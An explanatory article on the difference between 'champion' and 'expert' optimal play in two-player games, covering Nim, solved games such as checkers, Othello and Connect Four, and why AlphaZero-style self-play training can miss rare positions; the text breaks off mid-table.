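# Champion and expert: two notions of optimal play in games, and which of them reinforcement learning achieves

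## What do "champion" and "expert" mean?

Perfect play in a two-player game such as chess, Go or Nim can mean two things. A champion gets the best possible result from the game's starting position, whoever the opponent is. An expert plays an optimal move in every position that can arise from that starting position. The computer scientists Bei Zhou and Søren Riis proposed the terms for programs that learn a game by playing against themselves. These programs play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human, but researchers still find positions where they choose bad moves. Both definitions assume that every position has a correct result.

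### Positions, strategies and values

In the games considered here, two players take turns, there are no dice or shuffled cards, and nothing is hidden from either player. A position consists of what is on the board, whose turn it is, and any history the rules take into account. In chess, that history includes how often the same arrangement has occurred and whether a king has moved, since a king that has moved may not castle. A legal move takes the game from one position to another.

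Maschler, Solan and Zamir's *Game Theory* defines a strategy in chess as a function that gives a legal move for every situation in which the player could have to move. A winning strategy for White wins from the opening position against every strategy Black could follow. Its moves could be dreadful in situations that never arise when White follows it, and White would still win every game, so the textbook definition already allows a gap between a champion and an expert.

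The theoretical value of a position is its result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly from there. One finds it by working backwards from finished positions, whose values are fixed by the rules. An earlier position is won for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Otherwise the player can avoid losing but cannot force a win, and the position is a draw. Each value depends only on positions nearer the end, so in a game that must finish, this procedure eventually gives the value of the starting position.

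Maschler and colleagues use this argument to prove that in chess exactly one of three things is true: White has a winning strategy, Black has one, or each side can guarantee at least a draw. Nobody knows which. The proof gives a method for finding out, but chess has far too many positions for anyone to carry it out.

### Nim and the nim-sum

Nim is a convenient test for learning programs because a short calculation replaces all this labelling. The game starts with several heaps of counters, and on each turn a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins, so there are no draws. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position. Chess is not impartial, since only White may move the white pieces.

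The first few values are easy to work out by hand. With no counters left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. A single heap is a win for the player to move, who can take all of it. Two equal heaps are a loss, because the opponent can copy each move in the other heap. Two unequal heaps are therefore a win, because the player to move can make them equal. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Ferguson lists the three-heap positions [1, 2, 3], [1, 4, 5] and [2, 4, 6] as losses for the player to move, and remarks that it is hard to see how to generalise from them.

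Charles Bouton found the rule in 1902. We write the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, and add each column without carrying, so a column gives 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The result is the nim-sum, which programmers call bitwise xor. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its nim-sum is zero.

Ferguson's proof has three steps. First, the empty board has nim-sum zero and is lost. Second, no move leads from one position with nim-sum zero to another, because a move changes exactly one heap, and so at least one of its binary digits, which makes the column containing that digit odd. Third, from any position with a nonzero nim-sum, some move leads to zero. To make it, the player picks a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and flips that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from one to zero, so the heap gets smaller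 and the move is legal.

Zhou and Riis trained agents on boards whose heaps are successive odd numbers. The smallest of these boards is [1, 3, 5, 7, 9]:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or nine, so the first player can win. Ferguson points out that the number of winning moves equals the number of ones in the leftmost odd column. Here that is the eights column, where only the heap of nine has a one. Flipping that heap's digits in the two odd columns changes 1001 to 0000, so the only winning move is to take all nine counters. The other 24 legal opening moves lose.

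Other positions have more than one winning move. In Ferguson's example [13, 12, 8], the player to move can win by reducing the 13 to 4, the 12 to 5, or the 8 to 1.

The rule is awkward for a program that learns from examples because it has little to do with how a board looks. Many boards that look different have the same strategic type, as Riis points out on *NIM*, a Queen Mary University of London web page where visitors can play the game. Boards that look similar can also have different types, which is just as bad. For example, removing a single counter from a lost position always produces a won one.

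### Optimal moves and fastest wins

An optimal move keeps the theoretical value of the position. In a won position it leaves the opponent with a lost one, and in a drawn position it keeps the draw. In a lost position every legal move is optimal, because they all leave the opponent with a won position, so we can't tell a good player from a bad one by their moves in lost positions alone.

Some researchers use a stricter standard, under which a player must also win as fast as possible and lose as slowly as possible. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses both standards. In Chomp, where players bite pieces off a rectangular grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses, the paper accepts any move that keeps a win and does not score lost positions. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four, it uses an oracle, a solver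 or database that gives the exact value of any position. This oracle gives a higher score to quicker wins and slower losses.

One of the Connect Four games printed in the paper shows the difference. The agent that moved first was in a lost position after its opening move. On its second turn, it chose a move that lost one turn sooner than necessary. The other agent replied with a move that kept the win but took one turn longer than the best available move. Both moves were scored as wrong, but neither changed who should win, so both were optimal under the value-keeping standard.

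Counting moves matters in some games because a player can keep a winning position without ever winning. This can't happen in Nim, where every move removes at least one counter and the game must end. In chess, pieces can return to earlier squares, so a player who looks only at whether a position is winning could move back and forth until the opponent claims a draw, which the rules allow after fifty turns without a capture or a pawn move. Databases of chess endings therefore usually store a distance. Heule and Rothkrantz report in *Solving games* that these databases hold the number of moves to checkmate or to a simpler ending, while some checkers databases hold only win, draw or loss.

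From here on, we use "optimal" alone to mean value-keeping, and we name the fastest-win standard where a study uses it. Error rates under the two standards are not directly comparable.

### The definitions of Zhou and Riis

In *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Riis use "champion" and "expert" for two kinds of optimal player. A champion always gets the optimal result against any opponent when the game starts from its initial position. An expert always plays the optimal move in any position that legal play from the initial position can reach. The paper used both terms from early on, when it called the two notions type 1 and type 2 optimality. Zhou and Riis posted it in May 2022, and its latest version dates from January 2026. The journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws,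 research shows* (2026). Champion and expert describe a player, whereas game theorists' older terms, weakly and strongly solved, describe what people know about a game.

To explain the difference, Zhou and Riis imagine a fighter who is superb on the open savanna, hopeless in the jungle, and able to choose which of the two every fight takes place in. The fighter is a champion, because they can win every time by choosing the savanna. An expert would have to win in the jungle as well.

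The five-heap Nim board puts numbers on the analogy. The heaps start with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and each can hold any number from zero up to its starting size, so there are 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 positions. The player to move has a winning move in 3,456 of them, and an expert must find one every time. A champion who moves first takes the whole heap of nine, and after that it can face at most 336 of the 3,456. It could play terribly in the positions it never faces and still be a champion. Given only heaps of seven and nine, for instance, it might take the whole nine and leave the seven for the opponent to take, when the winning move was to reduce the nine to seven.

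The definition of a champion is also surprisingly easy to meet for the player who moves second on this board, because that player's theoretical result is a loss, which any play achieves. Of the 25 opening moves, 24 are blunders that give the second player a chance to do better. An expert has to take that chance, while a champion may miss it and still satisfy the definition.

### What counts as the player

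The programs Zhou and Riis had in mind follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, starting from only the rules. Such an agent has two learned parts, often two outputs of a single neural network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, as an initial estimate of which moves are worth playing. The value network estimates the game's result from the current position, typically as a number between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.

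Before each move, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by running a fixed number of simulations, mostly of moves that the networks favour. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position and updates the estimates along it. The agent then chooses a move according to how many visits each one received. During training, the agent learns through self-play, playing many games against itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusts the policy network towards the moves that the search visited most, and the value network towards the results of the games. The improved networks guide the search in the next batch.

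Whether such a network is a champion or an expert depends on its search budget. Kong and colleagues allowed their Chomp agents 800 simulations per move. The same network is a different player with ten simulations, and different again with none, when it plays the move the policy network ranks first. Any of these players could fail where another succeeds. On a small enough board, a search could follow every line of play to the end and choose correctly without help from the network.

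How an agent turns visits into a move also matters. During self-play, Kong and colleagues' agents vary the games by picking moves at random in proportion to their visits. An agent that does this will sometimes play a move that it would never play if it always chose the most visited one.

Zhou and Riis's agents used 50 simulations per move on the five-heap board. To judge expertise, however, Zhou and Riis examined the two networks directly, comparing the policy network's first choice with the winning move. A bad result on that test shows that the network alone is not an expert, but it doesn't show how the network would do with 50 simulations per move.

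### Measured strength

Most published claims about game programs are about measured strength, rather than about champions or experts. Measured strength is a player's results against a particular set of opponents, usually given as an Elo rating, a number calculated from wins, draws and losses. Kong and colleagues use "superhuman play" for this kind of strength, meaning performance above human level or above strong existing programs. They use "perfect play" to mean an optimal move in every legal position, which is the expert's standard.

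Measured strength is the weakest of the three notions. A champion must hold its own against any opponent, even one who has spent a year searching for a single line that beats it, and no tournament includes every possible opponent. Zhou and Riis present Elo ratings as their "champion measure", which seems to overstate what the ratings show. Their agents played against earlier versions of themselves, and a player can beat all its earlier versions while sharing a weakness with them. Riis makes a similar point in the announcement from Queen Mary University of London, warning that "impressive performance alone is not proof" that a system has learned the principle behind a game.

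It is much easier to show that a player is not a champion or an expert. A single loss from a starting position that the player should have won or drawn shows that it is not a champion, and a single move that throws away a win or a draw shows that it is not an expert. Both tests require knowing the correct value of the position. In Nim, anyone can compute this value by hand. In chess, the value of the starting position is unknown, so when a program draws with White, nobody knows whether it missed a forced win.

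## How do the two notions relate to weakly and strongly solved games?

Long before Zhou and Riis compared champions with experts, researchers made a similar distinction between two ways of solving a game. The definitions in use today come from Allis's doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), which distinguished three levels of solution. Allis credited the names of the first two to Paul Colley and the third to Donald Michie.

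### Three levels of solution

A game is ultra-weakly solved when we know the theoretical value of its starting position. It is weakly solved when we also know a strategy for each player that secures at least that value from the start. It is strongly solved when we know a strategy that secures the value of every legal position. A strong solution is also a weak one. A weak solution also gives the value, because that is the result when the two strategies play each other.

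Allis adds that the strategies must run on reasonable resources, roughly a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, since a program that searched every line to the end would play perfectly given enough time.

Tic-tac-toe, which is a draw under optimal play, shows the difference between a weak and a strong solution. A player with a weak solution must get at least a draw in every game, but need not win when the opponent makes a mistake. With a strong solution, the player must also take advantage of every mistake.

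The terms are still in use. A 2002 survey of solved games by van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck uses them, as does Müller (2023), *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, a conference talk that updates the survey. In the talk, "solved" means weakly solved unless Müller says otherwise.

### Hex, checkers, Othello and Connect Four

Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so there are no draws. In 1952 John Nash proved that the first player wins on every board with equal sides, using an argument now called strategy stealing.

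Suppose the second player in Hex had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and use the second player's strategy from there on. If the strategy ever called for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player would place a new stone anywhere and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have a winning strategy.

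The proof doesn't give a single move of that strategy. To find actual strategies, researchers have had to search one board size at a time. By Müller's account, they had strong solutions up to 6×6 and weak solutions for every opening move up to 9×9. On the 10×10 board, they had solved the centre opening.

Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*, proving that it is a draw. As Müller describes, they built a database of every position with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the opening until they reached it. The work took about 10¹⁴ calculations over 18 years. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* puts the number of possible positions at 5 × 10²⁰ and reports Schaeffer's estimate that evaluating all of them would have taken decades.

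Othello is a larger game with the same kind of solution. Players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that perfect play ends in a draw. The proof started with 2,958,551 positions ten moves into the game, when 50 squares are empty. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the value of each one. Takizawa then picked out 2,587 whose predicted values, if correct, would prove the draw. Edax confirmed all of these predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

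Takizawa's program plays from a table of these results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to search to the end of the game. Takizawa describes the result as just above the criteria for a weak solution, because Edax still needs a lot of computation for some positions with 36 empty squares.

Connect Four now has a strong solution in a table that anyone can download. James Allen solved the game weakly in 1988, and Allis did so independently about two weeks later. In 1995 John Tromp built a database of every position eight moves into the game. A search takes seconds to solve later positions, so the database was effectively a strong solution. Böck (2025) went further in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* and recorded a win, draw or loss for every position.

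Böck's program represents whole sets of positions as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams, and applies the rules to a whole set at once. It first works forwards, finding every position that can arise after each number of moves up to 42. It then works backwards from the full boards, labelling each position. This took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. The finished table takes up 89.6 GB, less than a fifth of a bit per position. Of the seven opening moves, the centre column wins, two draw and four lose.

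| Game | Solution | Result | Work done | Positions that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, equal sides | Ultra-weak | First player wins | A short proof, no search | Depends on the board |
| Checkers | Weak | Draw | About 10¹⁴ calculations | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Othello | Weak | Draw | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions searched | About 10²⁸ |
| Connect Four | Strong | First player wins | Every position labelled | 4,531,985,219,092 |

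The Othello proof examined at most one position in several billion. Awari, an African sowing game, is strongly solved, and so are chess endings with up to seven pieces.

### A proof and a player

Zhou and Riis present champion and expert as measures that build on weak and strong solutions. A player who follows a weak solution is a champion, and one who follows a strong solution is an expert. But a player can be either without anyone having proved it, so a program could already be a champion at chess and nobody would be able to tell.

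Zhou and Riis describe a weakly solved game as one where an algorithm "has learned" moves that consistently lead to a win from the start. This description blurs the difference between a player and a proof, because a long record of wins does not solve a game by Allis's definition. It also leaves out checkers and Othello, which are weakly solved but end in draws with perfect play.

On a large Hex board, Nash's proof guarantees that the first player has a champion's strategy. Some program might be following one, but showing this would require checking its replies to everything the second player could do.

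Proving a result also takes much more work than playing well. Müller points out that a program playing a game can look at a few promising moves for each side, whereas a program solving it cannot ignore any move by the losing side. Takizawa found that much of the computing for Othello went into positions where one side already seemed well ahead, some of which took Edax a long time to solve. Takizawa suggests that Edax's estimates may have large systematic errors in positions that rarely come up in real games.

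### The positions a champion can meet

Let S be the set of positions that can arise when a player follows a fixed strategy from the start of the game and the opponent makes any legal moves. The player's choices outside S don't affect its games, because reaching those positions would require a move that the player never makes. A player that chooses optimally throughout S is therefore a champion.

A champion doesn't always need to be optimal, even within S. If it starts from a won position, it must play optimally, because every position it faces is won and a single bad move gives the win away. But in a drawn game, it may miss a win after the opponent blunders, as in Allis's tic-tac-toe example, as long as it keeps the draw.

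On the Nim board [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], we can use the nim-sum to count the positions in S. For any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the last heap makes the nim-sum zero. That size is always possible because it is at most seven and the last heap can hold up to nine. There are 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 ways to choose the first four heaps, so there are 384 lost positions. The other 3,456 of the board's 3,840 positions are won.

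Once the champion has taken the heap of nine, only 384 positions remain possible. By the same argument, 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 of them are lost, which leaves 336 won ones. A champion who goes first therefore needs at most 337 right answers, including the opening move, which is just under 10% of the expert's 3,456.

The true number is lower, because the champion's own replies rule out more positions. On the smaller board [1, 3, 5], we can follow every line by hand. The winning first move reduces the five to two. The same kind of count then gives an upper limit of 19 right answers, but the champion can meet only 14 won positions, including the start. An expert needs 40 right answers.

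Legal positions outside a solution's search tree come up all the time when both players make mistakes, and someone analysing such a game needs the values of those positions too. Hsu's lecture notes *Two-player games* (2018) describe these positions as "unreasonable", which is a little too dismissive.

### Semi-strong solutions

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa wrote that the program is not guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunders, and proposed the name "semi-strong" for a solution that guarantees this. Takizawa (2024), *Semi-Strongly Solved*, formally defined the term, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in November 2026.

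The definition begins with a tie-breaking rule that selects one optimal move in every position. One player always makes the selected move, while the other may make any legal move. Takizawa uses R for the set of all positions that can arise this way, whether the rule-following player moves first or second. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position in R, and the selected move wherever the rule-following player is to move. In the terms used above, R is the set S for a player who is optimal in every position its games can reach, including both the games where it moves first and those where it moves second.

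This puts a semi-strong solution between a weak and a strong one. A player using it exploits every mistake, and no opponent can take the game out of R. In games from the standard starting position, this player would be indistinguishable from an expert. A tester could tell them apart only by setting up a position outside R.

R is usually much smaller than the whole game because one side has no choice of moves. Suppose there are always b legal moves and a game lasts d turns. Then there are about bᵈ ways to play. If one player always makes the selected move, only the other player's turns multiply the possibilities, which leaves about b to the power d/2. With ten legal moves and twenty turns, that is 10¹⁰ instead of 10²⁰.

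Real games have different sequences that lead to the same position, so this formula is only a guide. Takizawa counted the positions in two games, standard Connect Four and Othello on a 6×6 board:

| | Connect Four | 6×6 Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a weak solution | 96,450,672 | 1,339,211,721 |
| Search for a semi-strong solution | 499,443,974 | 42,987,234,221 |
| Of these, stored for playing | 342,134,570 | 97,252,321 |
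| All positions | 4,531,985,219,092 | More than 4,473,922,545,824 |

For Connect Four, Takizawa used Böck's table as an oracle to put the moves in the best order. The numbers therefore measure the size of the solutions but exclude the work of finding the right moves. The last figure for Othello is a partial count because storage ran out at positions with 25 discs. The Othello solution also keeps the best possible score, which is a stricter standard than keeping the win, draw or loss.

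The third row shows how many positions the player needs in order to play, which in Connect Four is about one in 13,000. In 6×6 Othello, the stored positions make up 0.23% of the semi-strong search, and the rest is evidence that the moves the player rejects are no better. The stored positions are far fewer than even the search for a weak solution requires. A player can therefore play perfectly throughout its own games with far less information than it would take to prove that its play is perfect.

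### Equilibrium in every subgame

Game theorists have an older pair of concepts with the same structure. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Müller notes that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every Nash equilibrium gives the same result. Each strategy in the pair secures at least the theoretical value against any opponent, so both players are champions. Conversely, any two champions, one for each side, form a Nash equilibrium.

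In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter condition, subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game from some position onwards. A pair of strategies is subgame-perfect if it is an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the two strategies never reach. Selten wanted to rule out equilibria that depend on empty threats. For example, a company might keep a rival out of its market by threatening a ruinous price war that it would have no reason to start if the rival came in anyway.

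In a game that must end, subgame-perfect strategies are the strategies of experts. For example, the five-heap Nim champion that would blunder if it faced only heaps of seven and nine does not have a subgame-perfect strategy, because the blunder loses the subgame that starts from those two heaps. Its strategy is still part of a Nash equilibrium, since the first player already wins and the second can't prevent it.

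Selten's condition can change the outcome in economic examples, where both sides may lose from a price war. In board games it never changes the result between perfect players. An expert can do better than a champion only against an imperfect opponent.

The condition also covers positions that arise from a player's own mistakes, so it goes beyond a semi-strong solution, which assumes that one side never leaves its chosen strategy. An expert would still know what to do in a strange position, for example after taking over someone else's game.

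### A board with one decision

Zhou and Riis use another Nim board to show how much a champion and an expert can differ. It has one heap of two counters and N heaps of one, where N is a large number such as 100. They say that the first player should remove one or two counters from the heap of two, which brings the nim-sum to zero. To win, the player must take both counters if N is even and one if N is odd, so that an even number of single counters remains.

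After that, every move removes exactly one counter, so the players alternate until the opponent runs out of moves. A champion who goes first on this board has to get only one move right in the whole game: taking both counters when N = 100.

An expert has a lot more to learn. Each single heap is either present or gone, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ positions (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) in which the heap of two is intact. Each of these positions has exactly one winning move, which depends on the parity of the number of remaining single heaps (whether it is odd or even). Once a player has taken from the heap of two, all moves are equally good.

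A player that always took both counters would be a champion on the board with N = 100, but it would be wrong in exactly half of those 2¹⁰⁰ positions.

Zhou and Riis expect a self-play agent to become a champion on this board after relatively little training, without becoming an expert. They reason that neural networks have trouble learning parity, and that the agent has little incentive to learn it because it can win by memorising the opening. They offer the board as a thought experiment and report no training run on it. The numbers above don't depend on what a network can learn, but experiments would be needed to show whether a particular agent would stop at the memorised move.

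### When must a champion be an expert?

In some games, a player can't be a champion or an expert without being both. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses when the number left is a multiple of three. The first player therefore takes one, leaving nine. The opponent can leave eight or seven, and the first player must reduce either to six. The opponent can then leave five or four, which the first player must reduce to three, and the opponent can then leave two or one.

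The first player can therefore face a heap of 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 2 or 1. These are all the won positions in the game, so a champion who goes first has to be an expert.

The match depends on the starting heap, however. If the heap starts with eleven counters, the first player takes two and again leaves nine. A heap of ten can arise in this game, but the champion never has to move from one, so it could be wrong about that heap and still win every time.

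Zhou and Riis write that it is "intuitively plausible" that champions must be experts in some games, especially when the winning player can't limit the opponent's options enough to keep the game in familiar positions. They leave finding the general condition to future work. The small heap game shows that such games exist.

When a player starts from a won position, every champion must be an expert if, whichever winning strategy the player uses, the opponent can steer the game into every won position where a mistake is possible. It is hard to determine which games meet this condition. Takizawa's definition gives a region to compare with the whole game, but the paper measures the region's size in two games and doesn't look for a general rule.

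Nim on five heaps fails the condition at the first move, because players can't put back the nine counters it removes. Captures in chess also rule out many positions for the rest of the game. In a game that is a draw under optimal play, the condition isn't enough, because a champion may reach a winning position and still only draw.

The answer also depends on which champion we mean, because two players may break ties between equally good moves differently and so face different positions. Takizawa suggests that someone building a solution could keep the stored table small by preferring optimal moves that lead to fewer continuations. Zhou and Riis describe a champion that does much the same when it guides the game into its "comfort zone".

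All of this assumes that the player never departs from its strategy. Real programs do, because their searches are limited and some choose moves partly at random. Suppose an agent on the five-heap board fails to take the nine, and the opponent then makes a mistake that puts the agent back in a winning position. The agent may face any of thousands of positions that its winning strategy would have avoided, including those with a large last heap.

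Strictly speaking, an agent that might lose from the starting position is not a champion. But its results against fallible opponents depend partly on how it plays in positions that a perfect champion would never reach, and it needs some of the expert's skill to recover from its own mistakes.

### Lost and drawn positions

Both notions put little constraint on play from a lost position, where every move is optimal, so even an expert doesn't have to try to provoke mistakes there. Allis similarly pointed out that if a game is a win for one side, a program that has weakly solved it may show no skill at all when playing the other.

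The fastest-win standard helps a little, because it requires the losing player to hold out for as long as possible. Böck combines the Connect Four table with a search for the fastest win or the slowest loss, and confirms that the first player can win by the 41st disc on a board that holds 42. The second player can therefore make the game last until the board is almost full.

But the longest defence isn't necessarily the hardest to beat. After the first player takes the whole heap of nine on the five-heap Nim board, the second player is in a lost position, [1, 3, 5, 7]. Taking the single counter leaves [3, 5, 7], where three of the first player's 15 moves win. Taking two counters from the heap of seven leaves [1, 3, 5, 5], where only one of 14 moves wins. The second choice is better against someone who moves at random, because they would find a winning move about 7% of the time instead of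 20%.

A person might find the second position easier, because someone who notices that the two fives cancel out can ignore them and reduce the three to one. The best choice in practice therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the opponent makes, which the definitions of champion and expert leave out.

The same problem appears in drawn positions. Nine Men's Morris is an old board game in which players form lines of three to remove each other's pieces, and perfect play ends in a draw. Gévay and Danner (2014) point out in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* that in many of its drawn positions, one player is a single small mistake away from losing. A table that records only wins, draws and losses doesn't distinguish these positions from comfortable draws. Also recording the number of moves to a win doesn't help, because a draw has no such number.

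Gévay and Danner therefore aim for an ultra-strong solution, a strategy that raises the player's chances of beating the theoretical value against a fallible opponent. They work backwards from the end of the game, as in an ordinary strong solution, but use a wider range of values than win, draw and loss. Earlier attempts relied on rules of thumb about the current position, or on learning during play. Gévay and Danner report that their program is more likely to beat the theoretical value than an expert who chooses at random among the optimal moves.

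## What do self-play training and ratings measure?

The definitions of champion and expert compare a player's results and moves with theoretical values. A program that learns by self-play receives those values only at the end of a game, and the ratings its developers publish don't use them. The program could still become a champion or an expert, but neither its training nor its rating includes a test for this.

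### The training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applies one training procedure to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each. Every training game begins from the standard starting position. At each turn the agent runs a search of 800 simulations, then picks a move at random with probability proportional to the visits that move received. When the game ends, its result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A chess or shogi game that exceeds a maximum length counts as a draw, so a won position can be labelled a draw if the agent takes too long to finish.

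Each position in the game now has two training targets. One is π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and the other is z, from the point of view of the player to move. If p is the policy network's probability for each move and v is the value network's estimate, the training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. A small extra term discourages large network weights.

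Suppose the value network predicted 0.6 and the player to move went on to win. The first part of the loss is then (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Suppose also that the search split its visits 80 to 20 between two moves, while the policy network gave each move 50%. The second part is then 0.69, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.50 if the policy network gave them 80% and 20%.

The policy network learns which moves the search visits, whether or not they are optimal. The value network learns the average result of the agent's own games, because that average minimizes the squared error. Suppose a position is theoretically won, so its value under optimal play is 1. If the agent wins seven games in ten from it and loses the other three, the best prediction is 0.4. If the agent always misses the winning move and loses, the best prediction is −1, and the value part of the loss is zero even though the true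 value is 1.

Training can correct such a mistake if the search finds the win. The agent then starts winning from that position, and the value network learns from the new results. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau, 2023) points out that the search improves on the policy network only if the value estimates guiding it are accurate enough. Good labels are also scarce, because each game produces a single result, which becomes the target for every position in it, including those before a blunder.

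### The weight of a rare position

The training procedure reduces the average loss over the positions in its data. Let d(s) be the visit distribution, meaning the share of those positions that are position s, and let ℓ(s) be the average loss at s. The quantity that training reduces is

L = Σ d(s) ℓ(s),

summed over all positions. A position's influence on the networks is proportional to how often it turns up. The distribution also shifts during training, because an agent that changes its mind about an opening starts to see different positions.

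If a game has 100 positions, a position that occurs once in a billion games makes up one in 10¹¹ of the data. The squared error can't exceed 4, so even a completely wrong value there adds at most 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the average. The starting position occurs in every game and makes up one in 100 of the data, so reducing its squared error by four billionths would lower the loss as much as correcting the rare position entirely. The policy part of the loss has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Giving the move that the search prefers a probability of one in a million adds only about 14 to the loss at that position.

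The rare position would probably have no weight in a real training run. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, so a position this rare would have had about a 4% chance of appearing at all.

### How the search picks moves to examine

At each position s that the search has already examined, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

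Q(s, a) is the average of the value estimates from earlier simulations that included this move. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability the policy network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) counts the visits to this move, and N(s) counts the visits to all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the networks evaluate it, and its value updates Q for every move that led there in the simulation.

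In the version Trudeau describes, an untried move has a Q of zero, so the bonus is all it has. Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves, one of which has a steady average value of 0.5. The other goes untried until its bonus exceeds 0.5 plus whatever bonus the first move still has:

| Prior of the untried move | Simulations before the search tries it |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 40 |
| 1% | About 2,700 |
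| 0.1% | About 250,000 |

With AlphaZero's 800 simulations, the search in this example would never try a move with a prior below about 1.9%, even if that move forced a win.

The constant matters too. Zhou and Riis got poor results in Nim with values from 1 to 3, and settled on one that starts near 0.25 and grows slowly with the number of simulations. In the example above, this raises the wait for a move with a 10% prior from about 40 simulations to more than 300, while their agents ran between 50 and 100 per move.

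These waits are long only because the first move looks good. If its value were −0.5, the search would try the other move within a few simulations, because an untried move is valued at zero. A search often corrects a wrong prior this way when the value estimates are right.

Zhou and Riis give a chess example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built by volunteers on AlphaZero's design. White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy network assigned a probability of 61% to a knight move and 16% to the sacrifice, but the value network rated the position after the sacrifice much higher. The search switched to the sacrifice after examining 11 positions and found the mate after 15. In another position, built to imitate Nim, the policy network assigned 50% to a losing pawn move and 21% to the winning one. The value network ranked the two moves correctly, and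 the search switched to the winning move after examining three positions.

Search fails to correct the policy network when the value estimates are too similar to tell good moves from bad ones. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, White had a forced mate in five moves. The policy network gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, which is not especially low, and a tempting check 35.9%. The value network rated White's winning chances at 63.5% after the correct move and 64.5% after the check. Leela still hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions. On one Nim board, four million simulations were not enough to find the winning move.

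### Where variety comes from

An agent that always played its top-ranked move would keep repeating the same game. To prevent this, AlphaZero's training adds noise to the priors at the root of each search, the position where the agent has to move. The noisy prior is 75% the original and 25% a random share, drawn afresh for each search. Trudeau explains that the settings for all three games tend to concentrate the random shares on a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.1% draws half of the noise, its prior rises to about 12.6%. In the two-move example, the search would then try it after about 28 simulations instead of 250,000.

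The other source of variety is that AlphaZero chooses moves at random, in proportion to their visits. Silver and colleagues don't mention a point in the game when it stops doing this, but Trudeau describes it as choosing this way only for the first few moves. Zhou and Riis's agents did so for the first three moves of a Nim game and then always played the most visited move. After those three moves, the noise affects the game only when it changes which move gets the most visits.

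Stopping the random moves early makes sense because a random move late in the game can throw away a win, and then every earlier position in that game gets the wrong label. Trudeau describes a trade-off in which more randomness shows the agent more positions but trains it on the results of weaker play.

Trudeau's experiments with Connect Four show this effect. The agent chose moves at random for the first ten turns. The number of different positions it visited at each turn rose as the game went on, but the growth slowed abruptly at turn ten. After turn 18 the number fell steadily because many games had already ended. In Go on a 9×9 board, where games rarely end early, the number stayed fairly level through most of the game. To remedy the problem, Trudeau started some training games from positions other than the standard one.

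Even if self-play chose moves with the same randomness throughout each game, its games would cover a smaller share of the possible move sequences at greater depth. With 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 24 million ways to play the first five turns and 729 million ways to play the first six, which is more than 16 times the number of chess games AlphaZero played in training.

### How much of the game an agent sees

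Silver and colleagues trained each network for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step. That makes about 2.9 billion positions per game, or fewer if we don't count repeats. The numbers of legal positions in the table are common estimates, rounded to a power of ten:

| Game | Self-play games | Positions used in training | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | At most 2.9 billion | About 10⁴⁴ |
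| Shogi | 24 million | At most 2.9 billion | At least 10⁶⁸ |
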